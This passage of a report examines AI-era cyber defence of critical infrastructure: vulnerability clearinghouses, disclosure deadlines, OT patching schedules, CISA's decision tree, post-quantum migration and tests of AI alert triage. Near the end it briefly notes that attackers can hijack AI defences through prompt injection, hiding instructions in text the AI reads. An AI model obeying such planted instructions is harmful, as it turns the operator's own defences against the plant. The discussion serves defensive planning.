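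Little information is available about Gold Eagle's work since then. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that, at the launch, the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries and checking scan results. The next day, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly issued guidance on coordinated disclosure, separately from the clearinghouse. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's alert, was describing state and private schemes as other options for companies. There appear to be no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has validated or helped repair, so it is too early to judge whether it has succeeded.

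Even a well-run clearinghouse would address only part of the problem. Merging duplicates would save maintainers some reading, and a shared ranking would help them decide what to do first, but someone would still have to write, review and release each patch. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in CPO Magazine that Gold Eagle would need to add automated repair.

### Who should get strong models first

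Anthropic argues that limiting access to a strong model lets defenders use it first and repair the worst flaws before attackers have anything similar. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it admitted that no developer had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse.

When defenders have only a short lead over attackers, it makes sense to start with the most widely used software. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these vendors fixes a flaw, the fix protects customers who have never heard of Glasswing, including small utilities and operators abroad.

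The same criterion tends to leave out small vendors. A company that makes pump controllers for a few hundred rural utilities would probably not qualify, although its products may be easier to attack and its customers less able to cope. Operators in a country with no partners have to rely on foreign vendors to share their repairs. Anthropic seems to accept this point. After choosing about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

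The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust results it won't publish in detail. If Schneier is right, early access matters less, both to the partners who have it and to everyone who has to wait. But the Firefox results suggest that Mythos is better than at least Anthropic's earlier models. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in the version it tested with Mythos as in one it had tested with the previous model, though a larger search effort might explain some of the difference.

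Politics can also determine who gets access. CPO Magazine reported in July that Anthropic was on a US government blacklist, while the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks.

Early access is probably useful to vendors that can repair what they find, such as Mozilla. For a vendor with two engineers, the same model would mostly produce a longer list of known problems, unless it came with help to fix them. Small vendors and foreign operators have a fair complaint about lacking early access, but access alone would not help them much. Defenders' lead also shrinks every month that a known flaw goes unrepaired, because attackers' models keep improving.

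### When a patch reveals the flaw

Releasing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and the changed lines often show what was wrong. Skilled people have long worked back from patches to the flaws, and AI can speed up that work. Devices that have not yet received a patch may therefore be in more danger just after its release than they were before it.

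People who find flaws try to reduce the risk by waiting to publish the technical details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a usual delay of 30 days between a patch and publication of the full details. The company may extend the delay when a patch is unusually hard to deploy or affects very many systems. In the wolfSSL case, the delay was 55 days. Waiting denies attackers a ready explanation of the flaw, but they can still examine the changed code.

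The problem is worse for shared components. When the wolfSSL fix became public, an attacker could study it immediately, while every vendor that used the library still had to prepare its own update. Some maintainers publish security fixes without labeling them as such, which draws less attention from attackers but also gives vendors and operators no reason to hurry.

Anthropic will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. It aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and after 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch is out. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

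The case for shorter disclosure deadlines is reasonable. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so delaying disclosure for long may protect only the attackers who have already found it. A deadline also pushes slow vendors to act. But most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard have gone unpatched for lack of time, and a deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more of it. If details are published before a patch exists, operators can only block access to the flaw or switch off the affected feature.

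Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by promising to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Whether the new deadlines help will depend on how often Anthropic uses its exceptions. The deadlines give operators of old equipment less time between learning of a flaw and having to assume that attackers also know about it.

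## Installing fixes in running infrastructure

A patch protects a system only after the operator installs it. The exposure window opens when an exploit appears and closes when the operator removes or blocks the flaw. Its length depends on time-to-exploit, which is how long attackers take to produce a working exploit after a patch or public report reveals the flaw, and time-to-patch, which is how long the operator takes to install the patch. If the operator installs the patch before an exploit appears, there is no exposure window.

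### Attackers have sped up and operators have not

The security company Mandiant calculated that the average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI has probably shortened it since. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) warned in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours. The warning includes no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

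Operators have meanwhile become slower at installing fixes. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. CISA officials took these figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The figures probably overstate how well plant operators do, because most of the data presumably comes from office systems, which are easier to patch.

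A simple calculation shows how faster exploits affect operators with different patching schedules. Suppose an operator installs all waiting patches every *T* days, vendors release patches at random times in between, and an exploit appears *d* days after each release. Each patch waits up to *T* days, and the exposure window is that wait minus *d*, or zero if the operator installs the patch before the exploit appears. When *d* is smaller than *T*, the average window is (*T* − *d*)² ÷ (2*T*) days.

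| Patch cycle | Average window, exploit after 63 days | Exploit after 5 days | Exploit after 1 day | Longest window, exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (90 days) | 4 days | 40 days | 44 days | 89 days |
| Monthly (30 days) | None | 10 days | 14 days | 29 days |
| Every 3 days | None | None | 16 hours | 2 days |

Quarterly patching was tolerable when exploits took two months to appear. It had already stopped working by 2023, and cutting the time-to-exploit from five days to one lengthens the average exposure by only four days. AI may do more harm by increasing the number of flaws that have exploits. If ten flaws a year in an operator's equipment get an exploit within a day, an operator that patches quarterly has an average of 1.2 of them exploitable and unpatched at any time. Patching every three days lowers that average to 0.02.

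The calculation holds only if the patch comes before the exploit. If attackers find a flaw before the vendor does, no patching schedule helps until the vendor releases a fix.

### Choosing what to patch first

Few operators can install every patch within three days, so they need a way to rank them. Four methods are in common use.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or where an operator has installed the affected device.

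The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses data that sensors and security companies have collected on past attacks. It is probably less reliable for industrial equipment, because plants have fewer of those sensors.

On December 5, 2026, CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) had 1,814 entries with a due date, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but CISA can add a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it.

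Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. Staff answer a few questions about the flaw and the device, and the answers lead to an action or a deadline. CISA now uses such a tree for federal agencies. The full tree is in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, by CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

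A hypothetical flaw in the gateway that connects a remote pump station to the control room shows how much the methods' results can differ. Anyone who can send the gateway a message can take complete control of it without a password, and software can carry out the whole attack automatically. The vendor has just released a patch, and nobody has seen an attack yet. One utility's gateway has a public internet address, while another utility keeps the same model on a private cellular network. The EPSS figures below are invented, but a jump of this size is plausible.

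| Method | On the day of the patch | A week later, after attacks begin |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.8 out of 10, so urgent for both utilities | Still 9.8 |
| EPSS | 2 percent, so low priority | 70 percent, so near the top |
| KEV list | Not listed, so no deadline | Listed, so urgent |
| CISA's tree, public gateway | Fix within 3 days | Fix within 3 days and check for intruders |
| CISA's tree, private gateway | Fix within 60 days | Fix within 3 days and check for intruders |

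A week after the patch, every method rates the flaw as urgent. That is too late for the public gateway if exploits appear within a day. A utility that relies on the KEV list or EPSS would have left that gateway unpatched, while one that relies on CVSS would have rushed to fix the private gateway as well. One extra rushed fix may not matter, but so many flaws get high CVSS scores that a small team following them soon runs out of time. Only CISA's tree gives the two gateways different priorities at the start, when the distinction is most useful.

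None of these methods, as operators usually apply them, accounts for what the equipment does. In CISA's tree, "total" impact means that an attacker gains complete control of the software, whether that software displays a tank level or runs a chlorine pump. A plant would benefit from adding a question about what happens if the device fails or gives false readings.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA introduced the tree in *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive (an order to federal civilian agencies) dated June 10. The directive replaced two older ones, one on internet-facing systems and one on the KEV list. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies previously had two weeks to fix a recent flaw on the list and six months to fix an older one, wherever the device was.

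CISA publishes answers to three of the tree's four questions for every flaw with a CVE number: whether it is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain. The agency that runs the device has to determine whether it is open to the internet. The four answers determine these deadlines.

| On KEV list | Attack can be automatic | Control gained | Device open to the internet | Device not open to the internet |
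|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |

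Taking a device off the internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight rows. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, by the industrial security consultant Patrick Miller, points out that exposure is the only one of the four answers an owner can change. The worst flaws, listed ones that software can exploit for total control, need fixing within three days even on devices that are off the internet, presumably because an intruder who gets in by another route could use them immediately.

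Checking for intruders matters because a patch does not remove anyone already inside. The order of work matters too, because restarting a device to install a patch can erase evidence held in its memory. Inside Privacy describes CISA's recommended schedule: staff identify the affected systems within two hours, preserve the evidence and patch within a day, and report their findings within three days.

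CISA defends the three-day deadline by arguing that few flaws will need it. It analysed one large agency and found that only 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and the three-day share could grow as AI automates more attacks. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

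Agencies must start meeting the deadlines on December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP is applying matching rules to cloud providers from the same day and will withdraw approval from any that still do not comply after March 7, 2027. It also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This default seems sensible because an attack that needed a skilled person when CISA assessed the flaw may not need one a few months later.

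Some deadlines were already shorter than three days. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language used to build many websites.

The directive doesn't bind private operators or town utilities, although CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure owners to adopt its methods, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. It also wasn't written with plants in mind. Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that an industry coalition asked CISA in October for a separate directive on the control systems in federal buildings. That directive would also cover only federal civilian agencies, and Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* cites an official audit which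 found that CISA cannot enforce its directives even on those agencies.

### Official advice to everyone else

Colleen Ferranti, an FBI cyber official, said in September 2026 that quarterly patching no longer works and that organisations should patch continuously, in order of risk. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) also quotes Ferranti's colleague Jason Bilnoski, who expects the measures that would have stopped past attacks to stop those of the next 18 months.

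Australia's guidance of July 6 goes further for systems that face the internet. In it, ASD's ACSC tells government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises to find all their internet-facing services every day, remove the unnecessary ones, and rapidly patch or otherwise protect the rest against vulnerabilities of every severity. It recommends patching automatically where a bad patch is unlikely or easy to reverse.

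The Australian approach conflicts with CISA's. Under the US directive, an unlisted flaw that gives partial control and is hard to automate can stay unpatched for 60 days, even on a system exposed to the internet. The Australian reasoning is that attackers may use AI to chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal a user's name and another might let that user change a setting. CISA's decision tree rates each flaw separately, so it would not account for the combination.

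The Australian position is probably the better one for the few systems that face the internet, since AI agents are good at trying combinations and the patching workload is limited. It would be a poor rule for a whole plant. ASD's ACSC seems to agree, because it lets organisations use a risk assessment to decide which other devices would benefit from fast patching.

ASD's ACSC also asks boards to accept more frequent patching, brief outages and the occasional bad patch on internet-facing services, and to become less tolerant of services that no vendor supports. The board's acceptance of these risks protects engineers from blame when an update fails. Engineers who expect blame for a failed update but not for a delayed one will tend to delay.

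### Why a plant patches slowly

Suppose the vendor of a PLC at a town's well releases new firmware. Before the utility installs it, the company that built the control system has to confirm that the firmware works with its software, and the utility may lose support if it doesn't wait for approval. Someone then tests the firmware on a spare PLC running the utility's program. Many small utilities have no spare, so they test it on the PLC that controls the working pump.

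A water utility has to stop a well pump while it installs a fix. It picks a day of low demand, fills the storage tank, and sends a technician to the well with copies of the old firmware and program in case the new version fails. After the restart, the technician checks the alarms, the set points and the connection to the control room. Preparation can take weeks, even if the installation takes only ten minutes. A refinery or chemical works that runs day and night may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which might come once a year or less often.

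Safety instrumented systems take even longer to patch. An independent body usually certifies a safety controller with particular firmware versions, so the vendor may need a new assessment before it can release a patch. The operator then has to show that the safety functions still work, for example by simulating a dangerous pressure and checking that the process stops. Skipping these tests to close a security flaw could leave the plant less safe. Hospitals face similar delays with medical devices because they generally have to wait for the manufacturer to test and supply the patch.

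Vendors will not patch equipment they no longer support. If a controller has eight years of service left and someone publishes an exploit for it tomorrow, it will stay exposed for those eight years unless the operator replaces it or blocks the attack another way. Vendors' legal duties to supply updates differ between countries, but rules for new products do little to protect controllers already installed.

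### When the patch does the damage

In March 2008, a unit of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down for 48 hours after an engineer updated software on an office computer that exchanged data with the control system. Although nobody had tried to patch the control system itself, the computer's restart reset some of the readings. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water and stopped the reactor, as designed.

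A much larger failure followed in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed treatment and airlines cancelled flights. The update contained new detection data, not a patch, but it reached customers the way fast automatic patches do, with too little testing and to almost everyone at once.

Installing even a good patch interrupts a plant's operation. If each installation stops a pump for two hours, the pump is down for 8 hours a year on a quarterly cycle, 24 on a monthly cycle, and about 244, or ten days, on a three-day cycle. By comparison, the July 2026 attack on Braham, Minnesota, interrupted the water for a couple of hours. An operator who patched every controller every three days could therefore disrupt service more than many attackers would.

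The figures support patching different equipment at different speeds. Firewalls, VPN gateways and jump hosts separate the plant from outside networks, and an operator can often patch one without stopping the process, especially if a second unit can take over during the restart. Operators should patch these devices within days. They can patch control-room computers once someone has tested the patch on one of them. PLCs and safety controllers can usually wait for a planned stop if the operator has closed the network routes to them.

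### Protecting a device that has to wait

A compensating control is a measure that blocks attacks on a vulnerability the operator cannot patch yet or cannot patch at all. It ends the exposure window without removing the flaw.

The right control depends on how the attack reaches the device. If the flaw is in a diagnostic web page, the operator may be able to turn the page off. If the device needs to communicate only with the control-room server, a firewall can reject messages from every other machine. Operators can keep a PLC's mode switch in the run position. The security company Claroty recommends segmentation and tighter control of contractors' access, so that one exploitable flaw doesn't put the whole organisation at risk.

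Some firewalls can also recognise and drop the traffic of a particular exploit, which vendors call virtual patching. This is quick to install and requires no change to the device, but it works only if the firewall recognises the attack. An attacker with an AI model can keep rewriting an exploit until one version gets through. A rule that admits traffic only from a few known machines is harder to evade.

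US FedRAMP rules allow a cloud provider to skip the full fix if other measures prevent anyone from reaching the flaw from the internet or automating an attack on it. A water utility could apply the same test to a controller that its vendor no longer supports.

Miller goes furthest, arguing that plants have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, so they should put all their control systems behind one managed entry point and treat looking after it "as if it's the whole job". The attacks of July 2026 support his view because they needed no software flaw. But attackers can then focus on that entry point, and if it has a flaw that the utility takes 43 days to patch, an intruder can use it to reach every unpatched controller behind it.

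Compensating controls also become less reliable over time. Two years after someone adds a firewall rule, a colleague investigating a lost connection may delete the rule without knowing what it was for. Operators can reduce this risk by recording which flaw each control covers, who maintains it, and when a patch or new device should replace it. ASD's ACSC accepts compensating controls and extra monitoring for unsupported internet-facing services only while the organisation works on removing or replacing those services.

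### Replacing the cryptography

The largest update ahead is to cryptography. Almost every device that communicates securely uses it, and much of it will need new algorithms. In a water system, cryptography protects the contractor's remote login and the VPN between a pump station and the control room. Some newer controllers also use it to check a digital signature on new firmware, which proves that the firmware came from the vendor.

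Governments had planned the change because quantum computers could one day solve the mathematical problems that protect common methods such as RSA. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the replacements as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and NIST has published standards for them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish the move by 2035. Their most important systems must change by 2030 for exchanging encryption keys and by 2031 for digital signatures.

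AI has made the change more urgent. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the algorithms that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a programming mistake will not remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

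Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told these owners to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some that commonly secure websites and sign software. The guidance does not say that anyone has broken those methods. For systems that cannot change yet, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a possible stopgap.

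*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's audience already had a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of approved algorithms. Neither that deadline nor the federal ones apply to a town's waterworks. In October, NIST (2026) published a report on the timetable and steps for the move, meant for technology providers as well as agencies. Small operators will probably get much of the new cryptography through vendors' ordinary updates to browsers, operating systems and VPN software.

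One reason for haste is that spies can record encrypted traffic today and read it once they can decrypt it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, and Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, links the practice to expected breakthroughs in AI. Old tank readings would be worth little to them, but network plans and operating procedures like those the Littleton intruders wanted could stay useful for a decade.

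Forged signatures are probably a greater danger to a plant than the theft of recorded traffic. An attacker who could imitate the vendor's signature could make a controller accept altered firmware as genuine. Unlike the theft, this becomes possible only once the attacker can break the signature method, so a device that switches to another method before then is safe from forgery.

### Devices that cannot change

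Some devices will never be able to switch to new cryptography. A manufacturer may have built the algorithm or key that checks firmware into a chip, or the vendor may have stopped issuing updates. Other devices have too little memory or too slow a connection. A common type of signature today is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main new signature standard needs 2,420. Over a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link, each new signature would take about two seconds to send, compared with a twentieth of a second today, and opening a secure connection usually involves several signatures. A server that polls its pump stations every five seconds could not open a new connection each time at that speed, although it could keep one connection open.

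Broken cryptography would affect the oldest equipment least. A PLC that uses the original Modbus protocol has no cryptography to break, and it already depends on the surrounding network for protection. Devices from roughly the last 15 years that have some cryptography are harder cases because their owners trust it.

An operator can protect old devices that don't support post-quantum encryption in the same way as devices with any other flaw that has no patch. A new gateway at each end of a radio or cellular link can wrap the old device's traffic in post-quantum encryption. The short cable between the gateway and the device remains vulnerable, but an attacker would have to visit the site to use it. Firmware is harder to protect. The operator can get it directly from the vendor, check it on a modern computer before loading it, and keep the controller's switch in the run position the rest of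 the time. This relies on people following the procedure every time, whereas the signature check it replaces was automatic.

Operators' purchases now matter more than the patches they install this winter. NIST estimates that a PLC stays in service for 10 to 15 years, so one bought in 2027 could still be running in 2042. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA warns some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and that buyers who ignore the problem could face "costly hardware replacement".

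Buying a device with today's post-quantum algorithms fixed in its hardware would be a mistake too. In late November Anthropic published research on attacks against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. The company said the results have no practical consequences for current systems but reduce its long-term confidence in structured lattices, one form of lattice cryptography. The NSA left the standards unchanged, and the weaknesses announced in December are unrelated. Still, an algorithm that looks safe in 2026 may not stay safe for the life of a pump controller. Otto reports that the NSA wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without replacing the device. A utility can ask a vendor for this before signing the contract, but will have much less influence afterwards.

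## Detecting intruders, and AI tools for defenders

No operator can patch every flaw or close every route, so some intruders will get in. Monitoring gives staff a chance to find them before they reach the pumps. The Littleton utility learned of its intruders only when the FBI alerted it.

### How monitoring works in a plant

A monitoring system copies the traffic between machines and compares it with the plant's normal traffic. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), sensors are usually placed between the control network and the office network. Operators can add others at the plant's outer edge or next to important equipment. A sensor that only listens is generally safer for old devices than software that queries them or runs on them, though copying traffic can still slow some networks.

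The sensor first runs in a learning mode, in which it records which machines communicate, how often and with what commands, to build a baseline. For the pump in the first section, the baseline might show that the control-room server reads the tank level from the PLC every five seconds, and that the engineering workstation loads a new program twice a year. After that, the system raises an alert when traffic departs from the baseline, for example when an office laptop contacts the PLC. Someone who knows the plant has to help interpret the alerts, because an odd command may come from a technician testing a new valve.

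In their August advisory on Siemens controllers, the NSA and its partners advise staff to look for signs such as connections from machines that are not engineering workstations, commands that change a controller outside planned maintenance, and new settings with no matching work order.

Physical readings provide another check. If the PLC reports that the pump is running but the tank level isn't rising, either the pump is broken or one of the readings is false. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes such mismatches among the anomalies a monitoring system can detect. This check is useful because staff can't always trust their screens. The security company Trend Micro reports that attackers in the Iranian-affiliated campaign altered operators' displays so that nothing looked wrong.

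Plant alerts are more useful when staff can compare them with office logs. Suppose a contractor logs in to the VPN at 2:10 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. At 2:14 the engineering workstation wakes up, and at 2:20 it sends the PLC a new program. Each event could be innocent, but together they look like a break-in. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the records in one place and searches for such sequences. The records need accurate timestamps. If the PLC's clock is an hour slow, the program change will seem to come before the login.

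### Regular traffic and disguised tools

Monitoring is easier in a plant than in an office because the same few machines exchange the same messages all day, so a single unusual message stands out. Office staff visit new websites, install software and work odd hours, so normal activity keeps changing. Sensors in a plant can also read the commands being sent, because most of the old protocols do not encrypt their messages.

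Plants run less predictably during storms, breakdowns and repairs, when staff do unusual tasks. Shared logins, which are common in OT, also make it hard to tell whether a particular person is behaving strangely.

Attackers can hide in regular traffic by imitating it. The AI-written scripts in the Siemens campaign posed as monitoring tools. An alert that fires whenever something reads the PLC would be useless, since legitimate software does that constantly. Staff have to look at where the connection comes from, when it occurs, and whether it writes as well as reads. An intruder who takes over the approved workstation and reads slowly during working hours may pass all these checks. Careless use of AI agents should be easier to catch, because an agent that tries many routes quickly tends to leave a trail of failed connections.

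Monitoring also has two blind spots. If an intruder is already inside when the sensor starts learning, their traffic becomes part of the baseline. This could have happened at Littleton, where the utility began installing its monitoring software six months after the intruders arrived. The sensor also misses traffic that bypasses it. A sensor between the office and the plant would not have received the traffic that came in through cellular modems in July 2026, and might have detected only that a PLC had stopped responding.

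### A thousand false alarms a day

A control-room server that polls 29 pump stations every five seconds exchanges about a million messages a day with them. If the monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those messages, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If an intruder adds ten more messages and the system catches every one, only about 1 percent of the day's alerts are real.

The next table assumes that a person needs ten minutes to check an alert.

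| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Real security teams also get many false alarms. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI alert handling, cites research that found false-alarm rates close to 99 percent and industry reports of 40 to 45 percent. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since an alert about an unusual but authorised action can count as either correct or false.

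Two people who also have to run a water plant might each spare an hour a day for alerts, enough to check 12 between them. An AI tool that does the first sorting, known as triage, would therefore have to close about 988 of the 1,000 false alarms and still pass on the real ones. A tool that closed every alert would be right 99 percent of the time but miss every attack, so 99 percent accuracy does not show that a tool is useful here.

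A small plant can also reduce the number of alerts by limiting them to PLC-changing commands sent from an unapproved machine and program changes without a work order. Staff at a plant that changes its programs twice a year would rarely see a false alarm. But these rules would miss an intruder who only reads data, as the Littleton group probably did.

### Tests of AI triage

Researchers at two US universities and Google ran the most informative recent test, reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). They replayed four days of recorded office-network activity, including a staged attack, through a real SIEM. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts one at a time. The agents could search the surrounding records and then had to close each alert or escalate it to a person. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts, and the other 1,022 were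 harmless.

The researchers first tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, and each missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. They then designed their own system, AIDA. The table's counts of harmless alerts are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a few records and decide (best of the five) | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 |
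| Decide, then answer self-made checking questions (worst of the five) | 158 of 225 (70%) | 69 of 1,022 |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 |

Agents missed many attacks because they often took an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, though they may just have searched for the wrong thing. One method dismissed 99 percent of the attack alerts for which its searches found no records, compared with 30 percent when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

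AIDA divides the work among three agents. The first plans the searches and reaches a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first's private reasoning, and the third either decides or orders another round of searching. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because people may never look at a closed alert again.

At AIDA's error rate, 1,000 false alarms would leave about 12 for people to check, which just fits the two hours available at the small plant. But the result may not carry over. Two types of web-server alert made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and none of them involved a PLC. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they later used to test it, which probably improved its score. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. AIDA scored almost as well with a small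 open-weight model, so an operator might be able to run such a system on its own hardware and keep plant data on site.

An agent that misses 40 percent of alerts could miss a smaller share of intrusions, because one intruder may trigger several alerts. If an intruder triggers five alerts and the agent's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing all five is about 1 percent. The mistakes are probably not independent, though, because an agent that misreads one alert is likely to misread a similar one. All five ordinary methods missed the same 26 attack alerts.

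Other evidence is much more limited. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a test on six invented alerts in which an AI agent made no triage mistakes, caught one more alert than a set of fixed rules, and cut the average handling time from 7.5 to 6 simulated minutes. *CORTEX* reports far fewer false alarms from a team of agents than from a single agent, but its developers ran that comparison themselves.

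Vendors have an interest in reporting good results. Dragos's account of the Littleton clean-up, for example, doesn't measure how often its product misses an intruder or raises a false alarm. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report that strongly favours AI defences, says the best results still come from controlled or pilot settings. There appear to be no public trials of AI triage or automated response in a working plant. An operator considering a product could ask the vendor for its miss and false-alarm rates, measured at a site with similar equipment.

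### Which responses an operator can automate

AI agents can compromise many office systems within hours, often when nobody is at work, so there is good reason to let software begin the response. But automatic disconnection is riskier in a plant than in an office, where cutting off an infected laptop inconveniences one employee. If software cuts off a programmable logic controller (PLC), staff may be unable to stop a pump. NIST describes responses ranging from doing nothing to shutting down the whole process, and advises operators to assess the effect on the plant before choosing one.

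| Response | What could go wrong | Automate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and phone someone | A false alarm wakes an employee | Yes |
| Isolate an office computer | One person cannot work | Usually |
| End a contractor's remote session | A repair stops halfway | Usually, if staff can restore access quickly |
| Cut the link between office and plant | The plant stops if it depends on an office system | Only after staff have tested running without the link |
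| Block commands to a PLC | Staff lose control of the equipment | No, a person who knows the process should decide |
| Restart a PLC or stop the process | Water, power or treatment stops, possibly unsafely | No, except through the safety system |

The safety system is an exception because it acts on physical readings, such as dangerous pressure, and engineers have tested what happens when it stops the process. A security alert is much weaker grounds for a shutdown. If software that judged a million events a day could stop the plant by itself, it would need a false-alarm rate below one in 365 million to cause fewer than one false shutdown a year.

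Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. An intruder who cannot reach a pump could imitate an attack so that the defences switch the pump off. CSIS warns that attackers can turn AI defences against their owner through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the AI reads.

Remote sites are the hardest case. If a well is an hour's drive away, an intruder may have an hour to act before anyone arrives. NIST suggests designing such sites so that someone can disconnect them or shut them down remotely. Software should probably detect the problem and prepare the response, with the on-call operator approving it by phone. In the meantime, the PLC should be able to keep the pump running safely on its own.

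### The international principles for AI in OT

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published jointly on December 3, covers AI that helps run plant equipment as well as AI for security. In this voluntary advice, the agencies ask operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it, decide who is responsible for it, and keep oversight and failsafes in place.

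Some of the risks the agencies name come from the model itself. It can become less accurate as the plant changes, for example after the utility installs a larger pump. It may also produce a plausible but false answer, and engineers often can't tell why it produced a particular output. The agencies write that large language models, the type behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

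False alarms also distract staff and can lead to mistakes or needless shutdowns. Even when AI tools work well, staff who rely on them for years may forget how to run the plant by hand. That would be a serious loss, because manual skills limited the harm in July 2026.

The agencies also ask that a person remain involved in important decisions and that the plant be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should first test a system away from live equipment. They should also know how many false alarms it raises for each real event, a calculation shown in the section on alerts above.

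The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI has no standing access to the plant. This may be the most useful safeguard for a small plant, because attackers who take over the AI system still can't use it to send commands to a PLC. The design suits triage, which only requires reading records, but it rules out most automatic responses inside the plant.

Vendors may undo this separation by building AI into their equipment. Some devices now have AI features that need an internet connection, even as officials are telling operators to take controllers offline. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether the equipment works without a constant connection and whether the operator can switch the AI off. A utility that learns of the feature only after installation may have to either give up a function or keep a connection that attackers could use.

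### Access for small operators

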